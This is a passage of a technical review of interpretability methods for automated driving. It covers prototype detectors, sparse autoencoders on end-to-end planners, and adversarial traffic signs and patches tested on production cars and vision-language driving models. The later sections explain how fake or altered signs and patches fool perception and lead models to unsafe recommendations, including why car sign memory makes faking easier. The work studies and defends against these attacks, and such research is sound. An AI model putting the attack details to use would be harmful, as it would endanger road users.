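| Detector | Mostly visible pedestrians | Heavily hidden pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Full CSP | 11.0 | 49.3 |
| Simplified CSP | 14.9 | 53.9 |
| One prototype | 14.7 | 52.3 |
| Four prototypes | 13.8 | 49.2 |

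The interpretable design therefore did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. An engineer can also trace a missed pedestrian to activations that were too far from every prototype. But the layers that produce these activations make up most of the network, and they remain as opaque as before. Feifel and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative and call for measurable tests.

The prototypes were also hard to interpret. In his later thesis, Feifel looked at the five pedestrians closest to each of four prototypes and found the prototypes' characteristics hard to distinguish. Even when the detector matched a figure to a prototype, it was therefore unclear what that prototype represented.

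He therefore replaced the prototypes with labelled body parts: head, torso, arm and leg. On synthetic images, the new detector missed 2.1% of close, clearly visible pedestrians with one phantom detection per ten images, against 2.3% for a comparable ordinary detector. The difference was larger when he trained both on synthetic images and tested them on real ones, where the new detector missed 10.0% on average and the ordinary one 11.7%. Further training on unlabelled real images reduced the new detector's miss rate to 3.1%, but an ordinary detector trained on labelled real images achieved 0.2%. Using body parts seems to help a network cope with new conditions, though much less than suitable training data does.

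Body parts can also be used to check detections while the car is driving. *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, 2023) proposes a separate network that looks for concepts such as arms and legs inside each detected box and compares its result with the detector's. This can expose false detections, but again not pedestrians the detector missed.

### Explanations as safety evidence

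In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles that lists explainability as a safety-related property. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) ask which explanation methods could meet the requirements of this document, two older ISO standards and a guide from the University of York. The NVIDIA researchers derived 19 criteria and checked whether each method's type of output could satisfy them, regardless of how well the method was implemented. One criterion requires a chain from a condition on the road to the hazardous behaviour. A heatmap contains no such chain, so it fails this criterion even if it is accurate.

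Grad-CAM failed 14 of the 19 criteria and fully met two. SHAP, which ranks inputs by their influence on the output, failed nine. Only structural causal models, which represent causes and effects as a network of arrows with estimated strengths, failed none. The researchers wrote the criteria and scored the methods themselves, and they interpreted "causal" in a strict statistical sense. They acknowledge that other readings of the standards would favour causal models less.

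Their own experiment suggests that an explanation's type doesn't guarantee its reliability. They altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog, rain or darkness, and recorded how an NVIDIA driving model's planned path changed. The fitted causal model linked only three of the seven alterations to the path, while a plain comparison of clean and altered clips found an effect for all seven. A system trained to identify the root cause from the driving model's later signals was right 30.4% of the time, slightly below the 30.8% expected from always guessing the most common cause.

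### Could thorough testing be enough?

A manufacturer could argue from such results that it does not need interpretability. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. A test directly measures whether the car stops, which is what matters to a pedestrian, while a concept score measures something inside the network that may not affect the outcome. Engineers can also test much more effectively than by driving at random, because a simulator lets them vary pavements, clothing and light independently and concentrate on difficult scenes. Van Dijk and de Croon found even the MonoDepth shortcut through testing, without looking inside the network.

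This argument is a strong reason not to accept a heatmap in place of a test. But van Dijk and de Croon found the shortcut because they already suspected that size and position might play different roles. Testers without such a suspicion have too many combinations to try. Twenty properties of a scene with five values each give about 95 trillion scenes. Testers can use a heatmap that highlights the pavement, or a "leg" direction that is weak for distant people, to choose which combinations to try first, and the tests can then confirm or refute the suspicion. An unreliable explanation is acceptable for this purpose because a wrong hint wastes only some testing time.

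The comparison with drugs also fails because a drug stays the same after its trial, whereas manufacturers update their networks and install them in new vehicle models. Suppose a company moves a camera from 1.5 metres above the road in a saloon to 2 metres in a van. If its network estimates distance from a pedestrian's position in the image and does not correct for the new height, it will place a pedestrian who is 40 metres away at 30 metres. An engineer who knows how the network estimates distance can calculate this error before the van is driven, but one who has only the saloon's test results has no reason to expect it.

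## Sparse autoencoders applied to end-to-end driving models

Even when a pedestrian detector is opaque, a tester can compare its output with the street and see whether it drew a box around each person. An end-to-end driving model has no such intermediate output. It is a single network that takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and usually a route instruction such as "turn left", and produces a planned path. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* that companies such as Wayve are already deploying such models on public streets.

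In the older design, perception passes the planner a list of objects, and engineers can test the software on either side of that list. If a car fails to slow for a cyclist, they can check whether the list contained the cyclist, whether the cyclist's predicted path was right and whether the planner responded. The NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash depended on records of this kind. With an end-to-end model, engineers have the images, the car's planned path and many uninterpreted numbers in between. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes the result as expensive cycles of changing the training data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

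A correct path is also weaker evidence of correct perception than a correct object list. A model that stops at a red light may have detected the light, or it may have stopped because the car in front did. Some end-to-end models have extra outputs, such as a map of occupied space. These show what information the network can extract from a scene, but the part that chooses the path may not use it.

### Rebuilding activations from a few features

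One layer of a network outputs a list x of d numbers, called activations. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more features to store than activations, so it represents each feature as a direction, which is a pattern spread over many activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. It rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

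x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The columns d₁ to d_m of the matrix D are the directions, and z holds their strengths in the current scene. An encoder calculates z from x. Training adjusts the encoder and D to minimise the squared error ‖x − Dz‖², while keeping most entries of z at zero. Without this limit, the autoencoder could mix every direction into every scene, and the strengths would be as hard to interpret as the original numbers. The common "top-k" version applies the limit by keeping only the k largest entries of z.

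Ideally, each entry of z stands for one feature. If entry 14 is active in every scene with a red light and in no others, engineers can reasonably call it "red light". Unlike in concept analysis, engineers name the features only after the autoencoder has learned them.

### Tracing path scores to features

Motzkus and Bernhard applied the method to two published models, GTRS and iPad, using NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. GTRS rates a large set of candidate paths, with separate outputs, called heads, for properties such as progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. The researchers left the model unchanged and inserted the autoencoder directly before these heads, where one list of numbers summarises the scene for each candidate path. Everything the heads receive passes through the autoencoder's features.

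The researchers named each feature by looking at the scenes that activated it most, and grouped features that were active in similar scenes. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, for example, and another to following other traffic. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. The researchers also used heatmaps to trace features back to the camera pixels, but they warn that these can mislead. A feature may represent lighting or the layout of the whole scene, and the design of GTRS can produce strong highlights in the centre of the image that are unrelated to the feature.

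An active feature can lower the score of the chosen path. In one scene, the chosen path went straight, and a strongly active feature for yellow markings at left turns lowered that path's score.

The influence of feature i on head h can be estimated from the head's gradient:

influence ≈ (∂f_h / ∂z_i) × (z_i − average of z_i)

Here f_h is the head's score. This estimate is quick but approximate, so the researchers checked the strongest candidates by setting each feature to its average value and measuring how much the score changed.

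They found that feature 58, one of those for a car ahead, influenced the traffic-light score. They attribute this to a correlation the model learned, since a close car in front often means a queue at a junction. This shortcut works while there is a queue, but it might fail if the model's car is the first to reach a red light or if the car ahead drives through one.

Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera's image in iPad changed none of the feature activations, and they measured no gradient from the prediction to that camera. The model had apparently learned not to use the rear camera, which could matter when a fast car approaches from behind during a lane change. They suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM don't use it either. The finding is valuable, but engineers could also discover this without an autoencoder, by blanking the camera and comparing the planned paths.

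### Suppressing three features

Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads of GTRS, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene without retraining the model. They scored the new paths with NAVSIM's rules, where 1 is the best score, instead of the model's predictions.

| Score | Autoencoder inserted | Three features suppressed |
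|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original model, without an autoencoder, had an overall score of 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder therefore lowered the score by 0.028, and the gain over the original model was 0.069.

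The drop in progress makes the result harder to interpret, because a car that drives more cautiously will tend to hit fewer things and leave the road less often, whatever the reason for its caution. The researchers may have removed a faulty feature or one that favoured fast paths. They selected the three features for their influence on the scores and do not establish what those features represent.

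They also did not compare the result with suppressing three features at random, a control that their other results suggest is needed. With nothing suppressed, five top-k autoencoders of different sizes produced overall scores between 0.418 and 0.552, and the best, with 1,024 features, beat the original model. Small errors in reconstructing the activations can evidently change the driving score by about as much as the reported improvement.

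The traffic-light score barely changed because it was already almost perfect. Scenes without a traffic light also receive the maximum score. NAVSIM therefore provides little evidence about whether the shortcut through feature 58 is dangerous.

### A model that starts from its route

Gagvani and colleagues, at Purdue University, built their own driving model, which uses a single front camera, and trained it on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations. The model first converts the last four seconds of motion and the route instruction (straight, left or right) into a list of 384 numbers. It adds information from the image to this list in four steps, generates 50 candidate paths covering the next five seconds, and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. On recordings not used in training, the chosen path was on average 1.40 metres from the one the car actually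 took, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three comparable models.

Their autoencoder rebuilt the final list from 384 features, with at most 24 active at once. The researchers linked features that tended to be active in the same scenes and found four main groups, which corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. They then assigned each scene to its most active group and recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, although they had not used the instructions to form the groups.

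The route is one of the model's inputs and the list of numbers starts from it, so this result is a useful check that the autoencoder can find something known to be there, but weak evidence that it would find an unknown fault. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been right for that share of scenes.

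### How much depends on the image

The researchers then measured how strongly each input affected the features. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three routes and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in the features among the inputs and their combinations.

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
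|---|---|
| Route | 26.1 |
| Past motion | 24.0 |
| Route and past motion in combination | 16.9 |
| Image | 14.3 |
| Image and route in combination | 7.2 |
| Image and past motion in combination | 6.9 |
| All three in combination | 4.4 |

The image's direct share, 14.3%, measures how much the features vary with the image after averaging over routes and past motion. The interactions measure effects of the image that depend on the other inputs. For example, a red light might change the features a lot when the car is moving and hardly at all when it is stationary. The three interactions that involve the image total 18.5%, so the image contributes to about a third of the variation. The other two-thirds comes from the route and past motion alone.

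A planner needs to know the car's speed and where it is going, so a large share for past motion is not in itself a fault. The shares also depend on the values the researchers chose. If they had compared histories of 5 and 7 metres per second, past motion would probably have accounted for less. A share of the total variation is also a poor measure of importance for safety, because an event such as a child stepping out between parked cars appears in very few images and contributes almost nothing to the total.

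The main concern is that a model may learn to continue the car's past motion instead of responding to the scene. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed well on recorded drives using little more than that motion. Suppose a driver takes four seconds to stop at a red light, and the dataset has four samples per second. In the first of the 16 samples, the history shows steady driving, so continuing the past motion gives the wrong prediction. In the other 15, the car is already braking, so a model can predict the stop from past motion without using the light. On the road, the model has to start braking itself, as in the first sample.

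### Changing the traffic light

A more direct test is to change only the image. Gagvani and colleagues used an AI image editor to alter 615 scenes. The edits included 193 lights changed from green to red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. In one published example, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, a new stop sign shortened the path. The model cannot have been relying on motion history alone, because that history was identical before and after each edit.

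However, these are selected examples, and the researchers do not report how often a red light made the model stop. In one failure case, a clearly visible new stop sign shortened the path only slightly. The editor also made mistakes, such as deleting parked cars while adding a sign, so some changes in the features may be unrelated to the intended edit.

The researchers then tested whether the features that responded to an edit also controlled the car's behaviour, by increasing one feature at a time and measuring the change in planned braking. If a feature became more active when a light turned red, increasing it should make the car brake harder. Planned braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, where chance would give about half. The correlation was 0.17, so a feature's response to the edit explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

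Naming features after their groups can therefore mislead engineers about what the features do. Feature 137, which increased braking most reliably, belongs to the group for fast, straight driving.

Finally, the researchers trained a small add-on that used the autoencoder's features to correct the scores of the candidate paths. It reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. The same add-on reduced the error by 2.74% when it used the raw activations, and by 2.86% when it used an encoder trained from scratch on this task alone. The autoencoder's features thus contain useful information, but most of the improvement came from adding a second scorer, and the autoencoder contributed only about 1 centimetre.

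### Recorded drives and incomplete features

Neither study let a model drive a car. Gagvani and colleagues compared planned paths with recorded ones, which didn't show whether the model could recover from its own mistakes. NAVSIM simulates each plan for four seconds, but other road users follow their recorded movements and don't react to the car. An intervention that improves scores under these conditions could still cause problems in traffic, for example by making the car brake so cautiously that it surprises the driver behind.

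The autoencoders also lose information. The one that Motzkus and Bernhard used for their intervention reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the activations, yet inserting it lowered the driving score. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, found much larger losses in three models that combine scene prediction with planning. Ordinary sparse autoencoders explained 58%, 66% and 80% of the variance. Their own version, which groups directions into blocks and links neighbouring parts of the image, explained 67%, 74% and 86%.

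Tao and colleagues also measured how well a single block could locate objects in the image. In one set of tests, the average F1 score was 0.65 for roads and 0.32 for cars, but only 0.05 for traffic lights. Traffic lights take up very little of an image, which makes them harder to locate precisely. Even so, an engineer looking among these blocks for one that represented traffic lights would probably not find a clear candidate.

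Their interventions avoid one weakness of the earlier study by adding the desired change to the original activations instead of replacing them with an imperfect copy. The researchers picked 16 simulated crashes and searched for changes that would prevent them. In 11 cases, the car avoided an at-fault collision in all three runs, but it also passed every other driving check each time in only six of these. They searched and tested on the same scenes, so the success rate on new ones could be much lower.

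Random changes were also tested in two of the scenes. In one, three random directions within the same block all failed to prevent the crash, which suggests that the chosen direction mattered. In the other, one of three random alternatives also worked. The chosen changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times the size of the original activations, so they provide little evidence about how the model behaves in normal operation.

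### Criticism of sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features the network uses. The true features of a real network are unknown, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic test, where some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The top-k type, which both driving studies used, recovered 43%.

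The features they recovered were almost all the most common ones. This is a serious problem for driving, where the dangerous features may be rare. An autoencoder gains little by representing something that appears in one scene in 100,000, because leaving it out hardly affects the average error. The Purdue autoencoder also had only as many features as the layer had values, so if the layer stores more features than that, the autoencoder could not have found them all. For both reasons, failing to find a dangerous feature is weak evidence that none exists.

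Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's answers, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Features that people can name and use to change behaviour are therefore not necessarily features the network itself uses. The researchers criticise how the field evaluates autoencoders but do not reject the method. The results may not carry over to driving models, but the same control would be easy to run there.

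Some leading laboratories have become less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that autoencoder features were worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful requests to a language model, especially requests unlike the training examples. They made further basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of breaking whole networks down into interpretable parts towards more immediate safety work.

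Smith and colleagues did find autoencoders fairly helpful for noticing spurious correlations in their data, which is also the most convincing use in the driving studies. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In the case of feature 58, the autoencoder only suggested what to test. Engineers could check the suspicion by erasing the car ahead from images of red lights and seeing whether the model still plans to stop.

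Engineers may not need an autoencoder to read a network's features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and the evidence comes from image and language models. If it also holds for driving models, engineers could study the neurons directly and avoid the errors an autoencoder introduces when it reconstructs the activations.

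## Adversarial traffic signs tested on production cars

Engineers search a network for shortcuts to find errors that could happen by accident, but an attacker looks for an error to exploit and can often find one without understanding the network. Since 2017, researchers have published several kinds of altered traffic sign that people read correctly but detectors miss or misread. They tested nearly all of these on freely available detectors. Most of the published attacks fail on production cars, but a few work every time.

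### Why small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has n inputs with equal weights w, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε. If all the changes push the output the same way, it shifts by

n × w × ε

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the output by only

√n × w × ε

The aligned changes are therefore √n times as effective. A picture of a sign might have 10,000 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0.01 on each pixel. Changing every pixel by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice, shifts the score by 1 if the changes are aligned but by about 0.01 if they are random. A sticker that covers 4% of the sign changes only 400 pixels, so each has to change by 0.25 to shift the score by 1, which is why stickers are usually visible.

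Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier with n inputs, random noise has to be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change before it alters the answer. In a worked example with 2,500 inputs, where √n is 50, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that a linear classifier tolerated at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial change.

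This account applies only partly to deep networks. Fawzi and colleagues extended their proof to networks whose decision boundary (the set of images on which a network is undecided between two classes) is nearly flat close to the image. Their estimates matched the image networks of the time well, but a flat boundary is a good approximation only for tiny alterations, and a sticker changes an image much more. The account also doesn't explain why networks give weight to patterns that people ignore, or why a sign designed to fool one network often fools another. Attacks on production cars depend on this transfer between networks, because attackers can't inspect a car's network and have to design their signs using a public one.

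According to Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, researchers still do not agree on what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis propose that a major cause is superposition, in which features share activations and interfere with each other, so activating one also slightly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks exploit this interference. In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In a real image network, they showed only that training against attacks reduced superposition.

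*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that such training makes a network abandon features that predict well on clean images but break under small changes. With fewer features to store, the network needs less overlap. If so, the reduced superposition could be a by-product of the training, and the result from the real network is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. Cammarata's objection to the classic evidence for superposition also applies here.

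### Thirty combinations on four cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers drove one production car past altered speed-limit signs on a test track in Israel at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the system, and those did so on almost every lap. Some made it freeze for about a minute, which the researchers counted as a success. They had chosen the printed signs from about 1,500 candidates, mainly because they fooled another network, so the 40% applies only to the most promising designs.

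Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative test so far, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands, which they identify only as four of these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. On the roof of a car park, they drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign, a 25 mph speed-limit sign or both, depending on which signs it could recognise. They recreated three published attacks meant to hide a sign from the car and designed each against two public detectors, which gave six altered versions of each sign. They tested each of the 30 combinations of car and altered sign three times.

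| Car and sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Car remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on detectors for which the attacks were not designed. The reported rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work on a car. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three runs.

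The average is reassuring about cars in general, but Car 2's stop-sign recognition failed every time against two of the six altered signs. The researchers informed the manufacturers but could not find out why this function was so much weaker than the others. An analyst rating attack feasibility would have to rate Car 2 separately from the other three cars.

An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The low speed also gave the cars far more chances to read the sign correctly. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure includes all sales by five brands, and they tested only one model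 from each of four of them.

The test measured the attack's success by what the car displayed to the driver. A stop sign missing from the display shows that the recognition system made an error, but the test did not examine whether any of the cars would have braked for the sign.

### How cars remember signs

Part of the explanation may be that many cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every run until they had passed its location, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds. This suits the display's purpose, since a new speed limit applies only once the car has passed the sign.

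Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car gets n looks at a sign, an attack fools each look independently with probability p, and one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to work every time, while faking a sign requires it to work only once:

P(hiding succeeds) = pⁿ

P(faking succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.9 and n = 20, hiding a sign succeeds 12% of the time and faking one succeeds almost 100% of the time. A fake sign that fools the car on only one look in ten would still succeed 88% of the time over 20 looks.

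Wang and colleagues' own measures refine this. They divide the approach into N distance ranges and measure the attack's success rate f in each. They then calculate the number of looks, m, from the distance d at which the detector normally finds the sign, the car's speed v and the shortest time t in which the car can memorise it:

m = d / (v × t)

P(hiding succeeds) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N)^(m/N)

P(faking succeeds) = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_N)]^(m/N)

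If f is the same at every distance, these formulas reduce to the simple ones with n = m. The value of m is uncertain because the experiments showed only that a car can memorise a sign within one second. The researchers therefore averaged over memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, which is enough for 2 to 45 looks. Twenty looks would correspond to a memorisation time of about 0.11 seconds. An attack with p = 0.9 would hide the sign 12% of the time if the car gets twenty looks, but 81% of the time if it gets only two, so the benefit of memory depends heavily on how quickly the car memorises.

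Unlike the simple version, the paper's measures also account for distances at which an attack is weak. One attack fooled the detector it was designed for in 57% of images on average. It succeeded in nearly every image taken from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of those taken between 5 and 10 metres. Its calculated success in hiding the sign was 6.6%. Another attack's calculated success against other detectors was 12.4% for its hiding version and 64.2% for its faking version.

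Both versions assume that the looks are independent, which is doubtful because consecutive images of a sign are very similar. If the same error persisted through the whole approach, an attack with p = 0.9 would hide the sign 90% of the time, however many looks the car had. The two successful attacks on Car 2 suggest that errors persist. With p = 0.9 and 20 independent looks, an attack would have only about a 0.2% chance of hiding the sign on three runs in a row. Either these attacks succeeded on nearly every look, or one error made the next more likely.

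Memory of stop signs can't fully explain the low success rate, because all six attacks failed on Car 1, which showed no evidence of such memory. Its network may be too different from the public detectors the researchers used to design the attacks.

Later results on faked signs fit the argument about memory. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested images that look like advertisements or graffiti to people but that detectors recognize as traffic signs. The attack succeeded in 97% of tests on cars from two leading brands, across two types of sign and several positions. The method was also newer than those Wang and colleagues tried, so memory may explain only part of the difference between 97% and 6.67%.

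Ma and colleagues also found that their fake signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time in simulations of a complete driving system. As an example of the danger, they describe a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, which could make an automated car brake suddenly in front of other traffic.

### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

An error by the network changes what the car does only if the rest of the system acts on it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made more than 70% of detections fail without changing the behaviour of a complete driving system. It also cites a study in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. Neither the network's error rate nor the presence of a tracker and planner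 is therefore enough to predict what the car will do.

Some of the 2026 experiments measure only the network's errors. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven real objects, including three traffic signs, and photographed each from about 300 viewpoints. An image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 45% of the photographs. The patches almost never worked from less than a metre away at an angle of more than 45 degrees. Beyond 3 metres, they worked in 20% to 25% of views, and a car has to recognise a sign from much farther away. In computer reconstructions of 28 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, patches meant to make a detector miss a sign also lost much of their effect as the viewpoint and distance changed. The researchers designed each patch from a single viewpoint, so patches designed for a car's whole approach to a sign might work better.

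Vision-language models, which describe a scene in words and recommend an action, did much worse in simulation. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models with patches on a virtual bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a motorway. The models recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted in 73.5% to 76.0% of images with a patch and 3.8% to 6.3% of images without one.

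At the crossing, the attack reduced the share of images in which the models mentioned the pedestrian from 90–95% to 21–48%. LeapVAD had the highest rate under attack, at 48%, but recommended the unsafe action in 68% of images. These figures overlap in at least 16% of images, where the model detected the pedestrian and still gave the wrong advice. A separate check on whether the model had detected the pedestrian would not have caught these errors.

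The model also gave the wrong advice for six to eight images in a row, half a second apart. A car at 30 km/h travels about 25 metres in three seconds, so a rule that waits for several images to agree would not help much. But Fernandez and colleagues count recommendations and do not report how often the simulated car hit anyone. A real car would probably also have emergency braking that does not depend on the model's advice.

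In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four end-to-end models on the NAVSIM benchmark and measured whether the planned path would lead to a collision. The models included versions of GTRS, one of the models whose features Motzkus and Bernhard studied. In one test, they made barely visible changes to the front camera's image, which on a real car would require access to the camera feed. In the other, they digitally added one fixed patch to nearby vehicles. The table gives the percentage of scenes with an at-fault collision. The figures without an attack differ between the two tests, apparently because the tests used different sets of scenes.

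| Model | Pixel test, no attack | Pixel test, attacked | Patch test, no attack | Patch test, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 50.7 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 45.0 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The patch was much less effective than the altered pixels because the same pattern had to work in every scene. It still raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate tenfold, whereas a patch with a random texture raised it only to 2.2%. Collision rates reflect errors of the whole car better than missed detections do, but NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan. A car on the road would make a new plan several times a second, so it might recover as its view of the patch changed, or be fooled again each time. The researchers also had full knowledge of the models, which an attacker would not normally have for a commercial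 car.

Nguyen and colleagues tested moving vehicles, though these were small research platforms travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second. A single network steered by following the track, with no other sensor to check its output. False lane lines projected on the ground made the steering deviate from normal by 0.27 on the vehicle's own scale. Altering the pixels before they reached the network caused a deviation of 0.42, and overwriting the steering command caused one of 0.72. The last two attacks assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software. Someone with that access would have little need for an adversarial image, so the projection is the relevant result for traffic signs and other roadside objects.

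### Attacks on public roads

Investigators do not appear to have publicly attributed any road crash to an adversarial sign or patch. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one would attract a lot of attention. But an attack could also go unrecognised. If someone removed the sticker after a crash, the car's records might show only that the detector had missed a sign, as it might in poor light or when the paint has faded. To identify the attack, investigators would need the original camera images and would have to test the car's network with and without the pattern.

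Criminals also have simpler options, such as removing or covering the stop sign, which would mislead human drivers as well. The main advantage of an adversarial sign is that it still looks normal to people, so they have no reason to report it. An attentive driver can therefore read a sign that the car has missed, which makes the driver a better safeguard here than in fog, but a driverless car has no such safeguard.

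### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training requires extra computation because engineers have to search for a new attack on each training image and repeat the search as the network changes. A ten-step search needs about ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation. The finished network runs as fast as it would with ordinary training.

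Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reports that in an experiment with artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were fragile, adversarial training removed exactly those features. Fragile features can still be useful. If the exact texture of the paint helps a detector recognise a distant sign, a detector that ignores it may miss more unaltered signs.

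Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose it cuts the share of attacked stop signs that a detector misses from 90% to 40%, but raises the share of ordinary stop signs it misses from 0.10% to 0.12%. The training reduces the total number of missed signs only if more than about one stop sign in 2,500 has been attacked. No evidence suggests that attacks are nearly that common. A manufacturer might still want the protection because an attacker could target an especially dangerous junction, or copy a design that works against every car of one model.

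The protection may also not last. Morgulis and colleagues note that a single attack method, published in 2017, broke all the defences published before it. A network trained against stickers may still be vulnerable to projected light or to a pattern that covers the whole sign.

Engineers could also require more than one detection before the car stores a sign. With a threshold of five detections in 20 independent looks, a fake sign that fools the system in one look in ten would succeed only 4% of the time, down from 88% under the present single-detection rule. But an attack that hides a real sign in nine looks out of ten would succeed 96% of the time, up from 12%. The present rule seems better for stop signs, because missing one is usually worse than stopping needlessly, but it would make sense to require more detections before braking for an unusually low speed limit on a motorway.

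Sensor fusion avoids this trade-off if the attack does not affect the second source. A printed patch on the back of a truck does not change the radar echo or the distance that lidar measures, so either sensor can detect that the road is blocked. Radar and lidar are less useful for traffic signs, whose meaning is in the print.

A map is a better second source for signs, although the car will stop needlessly wherever the map is out of date. It is harder to decide what the car should do when the camera detects a sign that the map lacks, because the sign may be fake or may be a temporary one at roadworks, which the car must obey. Maps also need constant updating, and an attacker can look for a junction where the map is wrong. Wang and colleagues found 13 popular brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system combines the camera with a map or any other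 source.

Certified patch defences offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. In one design, the software divides the picture of a sign into strips and a network classifies each strip separately. The sign's class is the one with the most votes. If a sticker touches at most s strips, it can take at most s votes from the correct class and give them to a rival, which reduces the lead by at most 2s. The result is therefore certain to be unaffected by the sticker whenever

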